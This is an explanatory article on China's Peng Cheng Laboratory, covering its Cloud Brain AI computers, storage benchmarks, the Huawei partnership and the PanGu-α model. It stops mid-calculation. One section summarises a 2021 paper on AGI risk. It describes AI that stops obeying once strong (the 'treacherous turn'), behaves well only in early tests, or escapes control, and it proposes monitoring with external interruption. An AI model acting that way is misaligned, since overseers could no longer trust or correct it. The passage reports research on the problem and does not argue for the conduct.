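# Peng Cheng Laboratory: China's state laboratory for AI computing and large models

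## What the laboratory is and who runs it

Peng Cheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室) is a state-run research laboratory in Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong. Guangdong province and the city set it up in 2018 and named it after a nickname for Shenzhen, "city of the roc". The computer scientist Gao Wen has led it from the start. Its formal field is networks and communications, but it is known abroad mainly for AI. It builds the Pengcheng Cloud Brain series of large AI computers, mostly with the telecoms and chip company Huawei. It has used them to train or help train some of China's largest early language models. In January 2025 the United States added the laboratory to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports require a licence.

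### Some computing terms

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve those predictions. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model reads and predicts. An AI chip is a processor that does the necessary multiplications and additions in very large batches. Huawei sells a family of these chips called Ascend.

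A petaFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand times that, 10^18. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens then needs

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations,

or about a week on a machine that really delivers one exaFLOPS. Machines seldom sustain their rated speed on this kind of work, so the actual run would probably take two or three times as long.

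A speed in exaFLOPS means little without the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, which gives roughly three decimal digits of precision, while FP64 uses 64 bits and gives about sixteen. AI training tolerates low precision, but a weather simulation usually does not, because small errors accumulate at each step. A chip built for AI can do many more FP16 operations per second than FP64 ones, so an exaFLOPS in FP16 is much easier to reach than one in FP64. Pengcheng Cloud Brain III ranked first on the IO500 list in June 2026, People's Daily Online reported in *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026). IO500 ranks machines by how fast they read and write data, rather than by calculation speed.

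### From provincial project to national laboratory

Guangdong launched its first four provincial laboratories on 22 December 2017, a Guangdong news site reported (Xu, Wu et al., 2017). Guangzhou's was for regenerative medicine, Foshan's for advanced manufacturing, Dongguan's for materials and Shenzhen's for "cyberspace science and technology". The Shenzhen project became Peng Cheng Laboratory. Its main host was the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. Other participants included Tsinghua, Peking University, three Shenzhen universities, the city's national supercomputing centre, two state-owned groups in aerospace and electronics, and the companies Huawei, ZTE and Tencent.

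The province's governor, Ma Xingrui, said its laboratories were meant to form a "reserve team" for national laboratories, the top tier of Chinese state research institutes, which exist to carry out strategic tasks for the country. Peng Cheng moved up from provincial status, though the date is unclear. In April 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory (2021) announced a doctoral scheme meant to strengthen it as a platform of the "national strategic science and technology force" in network information. In a text from about 2022, the laboratory described itself as approved by the central authorities.

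That vocabulary is suggestive but not conclusive. *The PRC State & Defense Laboratory System*, from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, places state-level laboratories above provincial, municipal and university ones and describes them as an integral part of the same "strategic force". But the state level also includes the State Key Laboratories, an older group that China has been building since the early 1980s, according to *China's State Key Laboratory System* by Weinstein, Lee and colleagues. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that specialises in China, is better evidence because it treats the laboratory as a participant in the national laboratory system. Central approval most likely came between the provincial launch and 2022.

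The laboratory's rank affects its staff mostly through the tasks they are given. The laboratory takes on major research assignments for the state and builds its doctoral training around them. Peng Cheng advertises for students and its director speaks at trade conferences, so it is hardly secret. Still, Weinstein and colleagues complain of the "opaqueness" of China's laboratory system, and MERICS remarks that Europeans hardly notice a laboratory like this one until the US government restricts it.

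Funding is the least clear part of the laboratory's organization. At the 2017 launch Ma told the cities to secure funds for construction, and Shenzhen's public works bureau later acted as client for the campus, according to *Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shibilong Park Phase I*, a page by its architects, SmithGroup. This suggests that local money paid for at least the buildings. What funding central approval added is unknown. LabIndex's *PCL* and other online sources give an annual budget of 10 to 12 billion yuan ($1.4 to $1.7 billion) without a primary source. No official document has been found to support the figure, and it should not be relied on until one is.

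Peng Cheng's closest counterparts do different work. Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, also a national laboratory, focuses mainly on network and information security. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city's backing, works on AI, and its main product is the InternLM family of open models. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017. It concentrates on what it calls intelligent computing, and in 2025 it helped launch the first satellites of a planned computing network in orbit. Peng Cheng's reputation rests more than theirs on building and running very large computers on the ground.

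### Staff, partners and students

In a text from about 2022, Peng Cheng Laboratory claims 31 academicians (members of China's national academies) and about 200 other senior people, including fellows of international societies and winners of a national award for young scientists. MERICS counts about 410 scientists in fields that China designates as frontier or strategic. The two counts use different criteria, and neither covers the laboratory's whole staff.

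Many of these people come from universities, and some keep a post there. Gao, for example, is a professor at Peking University. According to a recruitment notice from Peng Cheng Laboratory, an academician heads its group on intelligent networks, whose members come from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two universities specialising in electronics, and Central South University. They work on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and report more than 100 papers in three years. Recruiting from universities lets the laboratory assemble a team without first building its own faculty. It also makes the laboratory's output hard to separate from the universities', so its papers are difficult to count. MERICS counts 556 AI papers that the laboratory's researchers wrote with Europe-based colleagues between 2017 and 2022, a period that begins before the laboratory existed.

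Most of the research fields the laboratory lists are in communications: mobile, optical, deep-space and underwater links, new network designs, and the chips and optical parts that go into them. The list also includes high-performance computing and the Pengcheng Cloud Brain. This focus on communications helps explain partnerships such as the joint laboratory on computing networks that it opened with China Telecom's cloud business in April 2025, which Tianyi Cloud (2025) announced.

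Doctoral students supply much of the labour. The 2021 doctoral scheme with Southern University of Science and Technology, also in Shenzhen, offered 30 places in subjects from mathematics and physics to robotics. Students took courses at the university, wrote their theses on national research tasks at the laboratory, and received the university's degree, normally after four years. Applicants had to be Chinese citizens, hold a master's degree and support the leadership of the Communist Party. By 2022 the programme had seven partner universities, including Peking University and Tsinghua, and the laboratory planned to add at least five more the next year.

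Yunhao Zhang, a doctoral student in the laboratory's joint programme with Peking University, was a co-first author of a paper published in *Nature* in February 2026, according to Peking University (2026). The paper describes a single integrated photonic system that carries very wide-band signals between optical fibre and wireless links. Its subject, communications hardware, is in line with the laboratory's formal field.

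### Gao Wen

Gao received his doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Tokyo in 1991, according to Peking University's *GAO Wen*, and works on multimedia, computer vision and AI. He became known for his work on video compression. A video coder saves space by predicting each picture from ones it has already processed and storing only the prediction errors. A standard fixes the format so that one company's television can play video compressed with another company's software. Gao leads the working group behind AVS, China's own family of such standards, and chairs a national alliance of AI companies and institutes, according to China Daily's *Gao Wen* (2023).

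He is also an experienced science official. Informa's *Wen Gao*, a speaker profile for a June 2026 conference, lists among his posts vice-president of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of China's basic research, and chairman of the China Computer Federation. He is a member of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. He reportedly lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI in October 2018, the year the laboratory opened. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the Politburo's AI study session to that month and states that Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, presided.

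Gao was still director on 13 September 2026, when he spoke by video link to a forum in Shanghai on AI for science. Sun and Zheng (2026) reported his four proposals for Chinese research in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*. He wants scientists to move back and forth between theory and application and to stop treating published papers as the only goal. He wants funding to mix quick grants with long-term support and prizes for solving set problems, and to leave more decisions to leading scientists and their teams. He also wants laboratory results to reach factories faster, and he wants the state to build a national base for AI research combining computing clusters, scientific data and automated laboratories.

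That last proposal makes sense because few universities can afford a machine that trains a large model, and a shared one spares each of them from buying a small one. Gao also stands to benefit from it, since he runs a laboratory that builds such machines. The proposal conflicts somewhat with his funding plan, because whoever allocates time on a national computer partly decides which research gets done, however much freedom the grants allow. Besides sharing its computers, his laboratory helps run OpenI, an open-source platform for AI developers.

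According to MERICS, Gao is also interested in the "city brain", a system that helps run a city from its data. He wants one modelled on the human brain and retina that needs less computing power, organises its data better and can handle tasks nobody defined in advance.

### The 2021 paper on strong AI

In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called strong AI, which means systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent task. Existing AI needed a separate system for each. The paper, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), appeared in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Gao is listed last of seven authors, after Huang Tiejun, a Peking University colleague who then headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title means both safety and security,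 so the "security risks" in the English version include accidents and loss of control.

The paper traces the danger to three sources. The first is that nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its outputs, so a doctor who receives a diagnosis from one can judge its reliability only statistically. The second is that algorithms and hardware fail when reality departs from their designers' assumptions. A European rocket, for example, was lost because a number was too large for its hardware to hold. The third is "autonomous consciousness". A system that redesigns itself could improve faster and faster, surpass human understanding, and stop following orders. Consciousness adds little to this argument, since a system could improve itself and pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

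Liu and colleagues would assess a system by its capability, motivation and behaviour. Capability reaches a critical point when a computer can design intelligence without human help. Motivation matters because a system that obeys people while it is weak may stop once it is strong, a change that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "treacherous turn". On behaviour, they compare people and AGI to an employer and an employee whose interests may differ, and point out that such a system could adjust its strategy to its situation. Good conduct in early tests would then be weak evidence of good conduct later, so watching behaviour alone may fail.

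Their countermeasures begin in the research stage, with better theory and models that people can interpret. They would also control a system's basic values. A "value network" would steer the part of the system that chooses actions. The authors concede that the value network would be very hard to constrain directly, so they would put explicit, hand-written rules on the actions. Separate monitoring would follow the system over time and interrupt it from outside if it departed from acceptable values. The authors also want common standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security guarantees.

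Once AGI is in use, the paper's worries include deepfakes, design errors and malicious third-party components. For the system's own motives it borrows four options from Bostrom:

- Developers could write rules or goals directly. A system told to make people smile might then stimulate their facial muscles.
- They could limit the system's ambitions so that it keeps within a set range.
- They could start from a system with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent, at the risk that the motives change along the way.
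- They could give it a procedure for working out the right norms, without stating the norms themselves.

Liu and colleagues also consider teaching human values by reinforcement learning or by artificial evolution, which generates rules at random and keeps those that score well. They doubt that either method could reproduce what human evolution took millions of years to form, unless it simulated an entire brain.

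These remedies are mostly a survey of existing ideas, without supporting experiments, and they are not entirely consistent. The conclusion calls for AGI that serves people passively and does not learn on its own initiative, but the research programme recommends systems that learn how to learn. The authors say candidly that they expect an uncontrolled intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe by default, and that Chinese academics and companies focus more on developing AI than on its security. They recommend international cooperation and training more specialists.

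*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) is evidence of Gao's views, but only weak evidence of his laboratory's. The journal's English page for the paper lists a Peking University department as the affiliation, and a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project funded the work. It is unclear whether Peng Cheng Laboratory has its own AI safety programme. The main research fields in its doctoral prospectus do not include the topic, and its 6G group's security work concerns networks and private data. MERICS does call the laboratory an important voice in China's AI governance, and gives brain-computer interfaces as the example.

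## The Cloud Brain computers and the network that links them

Peng Cheng Laboratory has built or begun three AI computers since 2018. According to Nanfang Daily's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026), the 2018 machine is rated at 100 petaFLOPS, its 2020 successor at 1,000, and the third at 16,000 when complete.

### Pengcheng Cloud Brain I and II

Pengcheng Cloud Brain I ran on GPUs, the graphics processors that most developers use to train AI. It is not clear who made them or how many there were. They were probably V100s from the American company Nvidia, which dominated the market in 2018. Gao's slides for AI for Good, a series of events run by the UN's telecoms agency, list Huawei's Ascend 910 chip at 256 teraFLOPS (about a quarter of a petaFLOPS) in FP16, twice the speed of a V100. On those figures, 100 petaFLOPS would take about 800 V100s, if the 100 petaFLOPS is also an FP16 speed.

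The laboratory turned to Huawei for its next machine. They launched the first phase of Pengcheng Cloud Brain II in 2019, with a stated speed of 100 petaFLOPS and plans to reach 1,000 the following year, according to Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. The first machine's speed was also 100 petaFLOPS, so it is hard to tell how much Huawei equipment was running at that point.

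The new machine consists of Atlas 900 clusters, Huawei's largest AI product at the time. The clusters use Ascend 910 chips for the training arithmetic and Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processors to prepare the data and manage the work. Huawei rated an Atlas 900 at 256 to 1,024 petaFLOPS in FP16. It also reported that one had trained ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, in 59.8 seconds, ten seconds faster than the previous record. In September 2020 the project moved into a 3,011-square-metre site in Shenzhen's Shibilong Industrial Park. The laboratory planned to install four clusters there and start tests in October, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020).

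The finished machine has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, 2,048 Kunpeng processors and 64 petabytes of storage. Its rated speed follows from the chip count:

4,096 × 256 teraFLOPS ≈ 1,049 petaFLOPS, or just over one exaFLOPS, in FP16.

A machine reaches that speed only if its chips seldom have to wait. During training, each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, then exchanges results with the others before the next step, so slow links leave all of them idle. The laboratory and Huawei therefore changed the standard design. According to Gao's slides, they put four Kunpeng processors in each server instead of two ordinary ones, used data links of 100 gigabits a second instead of 25, and added enough switches for all 512 servers to send data at full speed at once.

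MLPerf, an industry test that measures how long machines take to train specified models, gives some idea of how well this worked. In the June 2021 results, 1,024 of the Ascend chips trained ResNet in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 for 1,024 of Nvidia's newer A100s. That is a good result for a chip rated about a fifth slower. But 256 Ascend chips took 1.75 minutes, so using four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times faster. On BERT, a language model, the Ascend system ranked first among machines with about 256 chips, at 2.69 minutes, according to the slides. However, the Nvidia times in that comparison come from an earlier round of the test, and Google's largest entry, with 3,456 chips, finished in 0.29 minutes.

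The laboratory opens 70% of the machine's time to outsiders, who have trained nearly 1,000 Chinese AI models on it, Nanfang Daily reports. The laboratory also trained its own PanGu-α and PengCheng-Mind language models on it. The number of models is a weak measure of use, since a student's image classifier counts the same as a language model with 200 billion parameters. Some of the time goes to competitions. The laboratory set aside more than 80 petaFLOPS, about 8% of the machine, for one software contest with over 5,000 entrants.

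### Pengcheng Cloud Brain III

The third machine is the only Shenzhen project on the list of major national science facilities in the 14th Five-Year Plan, which ran from 2021 to 2025. The financial news agency Cailian Press reports that the machine is planned to run at 16,000 petaFLOPS and is intended for research on models with a trillion parameters. In July 2026 it was still "under accelerated construction", according to Yangcheng Evening News's *Over 120 Shenzhen AI firms showcase strength at WAIC* (2026).

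By mid-October, 10,000 petaFLOPS of Cloud Brain III's computing capacity had entered trial operation while construction continued, according to Ruisi's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). Ruisi is a small infrastructure and property news site, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the 2026 completion date given in Nanfang Daily.

Ruisi describes the computing power as domestic and arranged in "supernodes", groups of chips with links so fast that software can treat each group as one large server. Neither the chip model nor the cost is public. Reaching 16,000 petaFLOPS would take 62,500 of the Ascend 910 chips used in the previous machine, but the real number is probably much lower. Another Shenzhen cluster built with Chinese chips reaches 14,000 petaFLOPS, and the industry classes it as a 10,000-card cluster, which implies chips several times faster than the 910.

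The number format is also missing, and it matters more than it did in 2020. Chips usually run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones; the Ascend 910 does 512 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second and 256 trillion in FP16. The new machine is about 15 times as fast as Pengcheng Cloud Brain II if 16,000 petaFLOPS is an FP16 speed, but closer to eight times as fast if it is an 8-bit speed. In either case, the figure can't be compared with the speed of LineShine, a separate supercomputer in Shenzhen, because TOP500, the main supercomputer ranking, measured LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOPS in FP64.

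### Storage records and what they measure

The laboratory's best-known results come from IO500, the storage ranking. Its score gives equal weight to bandwidth (the amount of data read or written per second) and the metadata rate (the number of operations, such as creating, finding or deleting a file, per second). AI training needs both, because thousands of chips read training data at once and the machine regularly saves copies of the model in case something fails.

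Pengcheng Cloud Brain II led both IO500 and AIPerf500, a ranking of AI computing speed, according to Zhong (2026), *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！*. AIPerf is closer to the machine's purpose than IO500 because it has computers search for and train neural networks. It is also less independent, since researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory helped develop it.

Nanfang Daily counts 12 consecutive IO500 wins for the laboratory up to June 2026. At two editions a year, the run would have begun in November 2020, a month after tests on Pengcheng Cloud Brain II were due to start. But each edition has several lists, and the newspaper does not specify which ones it counted. In June 2026 the laboratory led both the full list and the research list for the first time, according to *最新IO500榜单公布* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026).

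Pengcheng Cloud Brain III won those two places with Huawei's OceanStor A800 storage system. Huawei (2026) reports a bandwidth of 8,291.11 GiB/s (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes) and a metadata rate of 43,903,983.64 kIOPS, or thousands of operations a second. The score is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product:

√(8,291.11 × 43,903,983.64) ≈ 603,335,

which matches the published 603,334.58 apart from rounding. By Huawei's account this is 2.8 times the previous record.

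The geometric mean keeps either half from dominating the score, but a very high metadata rate can still raise it a lot. A hundredfold rise in that rate alone multiplies the score by ten. The test ran 79,680 processes on 664 computing nodes and reached nearly 44 billion metadata operations a second. Each process therefore averaged about 550,000 operations a second, or one every 1.8 microseconds, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross the network inside Pengcheng Cloud Brain II. Many of the operations were probably answered from memory close to the process or handled in batches. Huawei credits a multi-level cache and software that speeds up work on large numbers of small files. These are legitimate techniques and useful for AI datasets made of small files, but the metadata rate is a poor measure of how fast the system moves large ones. The measured bandwidth, about 8.9 terabytes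 a second, is less than a tenth of the 100 terabytes a second that Cailian Press gives as the system's capacity.

The result also belongs to the research list, where entrants push a system to its limits. IO500 ranks production systems separately, in its *Production ISC26 List* (2026). According to Gu's *国产存储系统登顶IO500榜单* (2026), a system must have run real work for a long time and have spare components to cover failures to qualify for that list. Jinri Redian's *华为存储稳居IO500榜首* (2026), a promotional article for Huawei's storage, compares the research list to Formula 1 and the production list to a family car on its commute. The production list is arguably the more relevant test for a computer that is supposed to serve hundreds of outside users.

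The June production list originally ranked the ParaStor F9000, from the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon, first. IO500 later withdrew that ranking because the result did not meet its reproducibility requirements, and the American supercomputer Aurora returned to first place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned Chinese supercomputer maker stripped of IO500 benchmark crown*. The correction concerned Sugon's system, not the laboratory's. The next lists were due at a conference in November 2026, so the June rankings may be out of date.

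None of this measures training speed. Storage can slow a training run, but making it faster cannot compensate for slow chips or poor links between them. Pengcheng Cloud Brain III still has no public result on a test like MLPerf, which would show how much of its 16,000 petaFLOPS a real training run can use.

### What Huawei and the laboratory gain from each other

In 2019 Huawei had a new AI chip and a new software framework for it, called MindSpore, but very few outside users of either. Nvidia's position depended on its software as much as its chips, since most researchers already wrote programs for Nvidia GPUs and had little reason to switch. The laboratory ordered 4,096 chips from Huawei and, more importantly, provided users who had to get them working.

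In 2021 the OpenI community brought developers together in Shenzhen to convert existing models to MindSpore. In rounds of roughly a month or more, they converted models, tuned their speed and accuracy, and submitted them for acceptance. After three rounds they had contributed more than 70 models, over 60% of the converted models in MindSpore's public collection, according to Gao's slides. In April 2022 Huawei and the laboratory set up a joint team to analyse and improve the Ascend cluster design (MindSpore, *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team*, 2022). Huawei could thus find faults at full scale in a state laboratory before commercial customers ran into them.

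Huawei then sold the design elsewhere. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily reports that 25 AI computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan, followed the laboratory's lead. It also reports that companies such as China Mobile and the speech-technology firm iFlytek built more than ten Ascend clusters of the 10,000-card class, and that shipments of the chips passed one million. The laboratory's own 4,096 chips are less than half a percent of that total, so its value to Huawei was mainly as a working example. It is unclear how much of the later growth the laboratory caused, because US export controls made Nvidia's best chips hard to buy in China and many of these customers would have needed a Chinese supplier anyway.

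The laboratory gained a supplier in its own city that would redesign servers and networks to suit it, and that no foreign government could order to stop selling. This protection was incomplete at first, because Huawei designed the Ascend 910 but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture it. US rules ended that supply in September 2020, the same month that Pengcheng Cloud Brain II moved into its site. The partnership also makes the laboratory depend on how quickly one company improves its chips, and outside users must convert programs written for Nvidia GPUs before running them on the laboratory's computers.

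On 8 July 2026 the Pengcheng Cloud Brain project won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award, one of China's highest science honours. The laboratory shared the prize with Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua, iFlytek and the three state telecoms operators. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓*, write that the project solved the problems of connecting the chips, scheduling work across the cluster and writing the software that runs on it. The laboratory's contribution is easier to see in this system-level engineering than in the chips, which are Huawei's.

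### China Computing NET

China Computing NET (C²NET) is the laboratory's attempt to link AI computing centres in different cities, so that a user in one city can run a job in another without making separate arrangements with the centre there. Without such a network, some centres were likely to have idle chips while others had queues. The laboratory announced the research plan in May 2022. The first phase opened that June, with Pengcheng Cloud Brain as the core and more than 20 public centres with a combined 2,300 petaFLOPS, according to Jinri Redian's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026). If that total included Pengcheng Cloud Brain II, that machine supplied nearly half of it. By July 2026 the network had grown to more than 40 clusters in over 20 cities, but there is no matching figure for their combined speed.

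A service of this kind has to take roughly these steps:

1. The user submits a program, points to the data, and states how many chips of which type the job needs and for how long.
2. A central scheduler compares the request with what each centre reports about its free chips, queue and price.
3. The scheduler picks a centre and sends it the program, packaged with the software it depends on. It also copies the data there, unless the centre already has them.
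4. The centre's own scheduler assigns the chips and starts the job, which saves its progress at intervals in case a chip fails.
5. The centre returns the finished model and charges for the time.

Mixed chips cause problems as early as the second step. A program written for Nvidia GPUs will not normally run on Ascend chips without changes, and the month-long batches at OpenI show how much work those changes can take. A centre with free capacity is therefore no use to someone whose program cannot run on its chips. The 25 centres that copied the laboratory's design reduce this problem, because jobs move far more easily between Ascend clusters. But Nanfang Daily describes the clusters now in the network as heterogeneous, meaning they use different kinds of chip.

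Moving the data is sometimes easy. The laboratory filtered about 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes to train PanGu-α. At 10 gigabits a second, the filtered text would take about 15 minutes to send, and the raw text about 18 hours. Large video collections would take much longer, and hospitals or city governments may not let their data leave at all. In his slides, Gao proposes sending the program to the data instead. A developer would write and test a program on sample data, and the program would then run on the full data in a sealed environment. After a review, the developer could take away only the results, such as a model's parameters. Gao acknowledges that someone could smuggle private data out inside those results, so the scheme depends on how good the review is.

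Splitting one large training run between distant cities is much harder than sending a whole job to one of them. Beijing is about 2,000 kilometres from Shenzhen, and light takes about 10 milliseconds to cover that distance in optical fibre, about 5,000 times the delay inside Pengcheng Cloud Brain II. The volume of data causes a much longer delay. A model with 200 billion parameters produces about 400 gigabytes of FP16 adjustments at each training step, which would take 32 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Researchers have found ways to exchange results less often, but linking 40 clusters does not produce one computer with their combined speed. The network is therefore best suited to jobs that fit within a single centre.

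Scheduling jobs across the network depends partly on who controls the centres. They have different owners, each with local users to serve, and a city that paid for its chips may not want to give priority to an outside user's job. A central scheduler also needs every centre to report its free capacity accurately.

### National and provincial plans

China's government has adopted the idea on a much larger scale. In February 2022, three months before the laboratory announced its network, four central agencies launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme with eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Most users are in the crowded eastern cities, while the west has more room and more clean electricity. Training suits a distant site because a delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter in a job that lasts for weeks. In June 2026 the east still had 55.9% of China's AI computing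 power and the west 32.6%, Jinri Redian reports.

In December 2023 five agencies called for a single national computing network, and in April 2026 the Politburo named computing among six networks to build in the new five-year plan, alongside power, water, communications, underground pipes and logistics. An article in Jinri Redian, which is publicity for a conference that the laboratory co-hosted, presents the laboratory's China Computing NET as groundwork for this policy. The laboratory's network has a rival in the National Supercomputing Internet, which the science ministry has promoted separately and which began as a way to link the state supercomputing centres. Sugon makes its own large AI cluster available through the ministry's network, according to Zhang (2026), in *WEC2026世界算力博览会盛启，共绘算力产业新图景*.

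Sugon's cluster makes it doubtful that Pengcheng Cloud Brain III will be the largest single facility of its kind in China, as Cailian Press expects. The cluster has 100,000 Chinese-made cards, so each would need only 0.16 petaFLOPS to match Cloud Brain III's 16,000 petaFLOPS. That is well below the FP16 speed of Huawei's 2019 chip.

Guangdong aims to have more than 1,000 exaFLOPS of FP16 computing by 2028 and more than 2,500 by 2030, and tells its computing centres to give priority to domestic chips, according to *Guangdong Targets Over 1,000 Exaflops of AI Compute by 2028* (Faisal, 2026). Xinhua reported in October 2026 that a Shenzhen official said the city aims to have more than 150 exaFLOPS available by 2030, but the report did not give the number format. If the 16 exaFLOPS of Pengcheng Cloud Brain III are in FP16, they amount to 1.6% of the province's 2028 target and 0.7% of the 2,185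 exaFLOPS that China already had in June 2026. If they are 8-bit, both shares are about half as large.

These percentages somewhat understate the machine's usefulness, because much of the national total is spread over sites that cannot work together on one model. Still, an exaFLOPS of FP16 computing made the laboratory's machine exceptional in China in 2020. The country now has more than two thousand times that much, and companies own clusters comparable to the laboratory's newest.

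## The language models trained with the laboratory's computers

Peng Cheng Laboratory has used its computers to train or help train three large language models. It made PanGu-α with Huawei in April 2021, ERNIE 3.0 Titan with the search company Baidu that December, and its own model, PengCheng-Mind, in about 2023. Each has at least 200 billion parameters, more than the 175 billion of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model they followed.

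### PanGu-α

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions of the model, with 2.6 billion, 13.1 billion and 207 billion parameters. According to Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the laboratory headed a joint team whose other main members were two Huawei groups and Peking University. The laboratory's claim to have led the team is plausible, since the paper's first author, Wei Zeng, works there. News reports, however, treated the model as Huawei's.

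About two thirds of the 1.1 terabytes of training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest from e-books. The team removed pages with less than 60% Chinese characters, pages with more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" ones, advertisements, and near-duplicates. Maria Antoniak, a language researcher at Cornell, said in VentureBeat's article *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* that the dataset and the use of Chinese were more interesting than the model's design. The design is close to GPT-3's, with one extra layer at the top that specifies which position to predict.

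### Splitting one model over 2,048 chips

The largest version takes about 750 gigabytes just to store, while an AI chip of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more, because the chips must also hold the adjustments to each parameter and a running record of past adjustments. The team therefore had to divide the model. Huawei's MindSpore combines five techniques:

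- **Data parallelism** gives each copy of the model different text to read. The copies then average their adjustments before the next step. This saves time but no memory.
- **Operator-level parallelism** splits a single multiplication. Each chip holds a slice of a layer's parameters and computes part of the result. The chips have to combine their parts within every layer, so they need very fast links.
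- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, and each group passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. The groups exchange little data, but some sit idle while the line fills and empties.
- **Optimizer parallelism** divides up the record of past adjustments. With plain data parallelism every copy of the model would store the whole record.
- **Rematerialization** discards intermediate results and recalculates them when training needs them again. It saves memory at the cost of extra arithmetic.

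For the largest model, the team cut the 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers, the parameters in each layer into eight slices, and each batch of text into 16 parts:

16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 chips.

The work is divided according to how the chips are connected. Each layer is split among chips in the same server because they have the fastest links. Servers in the same rack pass results along the pipeline. Different racks hold separate copies of the model, which can exchange adjustments while other calculations continue.

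The laboratory exaggerates on its page when it calls this "fully automatic parallelism". In the paper's sample code, a developer specifies how to split each operation, and MindSpore then works out what the chips must send each other. Zeng and colleagues list automatic selection of the split as future work. Still, developers did not have to write the communication code by hand, which was an advantage on a new kind of chip.

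### Which versions the team tested

The team tested the two smaller versions on 16 sets of Chinese tasks, plus a 17th for word prediction. It compared the 2.6-billion version with CPM, a model of the same size from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These are some of the "few-shot" scores, where the model sees a few worked examples before each question:

| Task (scores in %) | CPM, 2.6B | PanGu-α, 2.6B | PanGu-α, 13B |
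|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a passage, exact match (CMRC2018) | 3.1 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| Answer a question from memory, exact match (WebQA) | 4 | 24 | 31.2 |
| Pick the right idiom from ten (CHID) | 66.8 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to (CLUEWSC2020) | 70.1 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI) | 49.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 |

PanGu-α beat CPM on most tasks, and its larger version usually beat the smaller one, but the scores were low. Even the 13-billion-parameter version matched the reference answer on fewer than one in ten of the passage questions, and it did worse than the smaller version on CMNLI, a task with three possible answers. Some of the comparisons with CPM are also doubtful. The paper claims 14 few-shot wins over CPM, but its own scores give 13. Gao's slides, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*,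 put CPM's few-shot WebQA score at 13.1 rather than 4, which roughly halves PanGu-α's lead.

The 207-billion-parameter version, which made the news, has no scores on these tasks. The paper reports only samples of its writing and its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The largest version reached 15.59, compared with 17.69 for the 13-billion version and 19.33 for the smallest. The team judged roughly 90% of the largest version's poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable. The paper also includes long answers about cats that ramble and contradict themselves.

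The laboratory's page has download links for the two smaller versions of the model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but none for the largest. Yet Gao's slides describe the release of code, model and corpus as complete, and *Pengcheng-PanGu* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) calls the 200-billion-parameter model fully open source. The paper also states that the training method scales to 4,096 chips, the whole of Pengcheng Cloud Brain II.

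### How much training PanGu-α received

Estimates of the largest version's training text range from 40 billion to about 409 billion tokens. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) and VentureBeat both give 40 billion. But the model's own paper lists five sources of text, with the number of tokens in each and how many times the model was trained on them, which works out to about 318 billion. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) lists nearly the same number. The training settings in the model's paper imply about 409 billion, from 130,000 steps of 2,048 sequences followed by 130,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, with 1,024 tokens in each sequence. It is unclear why the three counts differ. The best estimate is probably 318 billion, because the paper presents it as a record of the text actually used in training.

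With the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took

6 × (207 × 10^9) × (318 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations,

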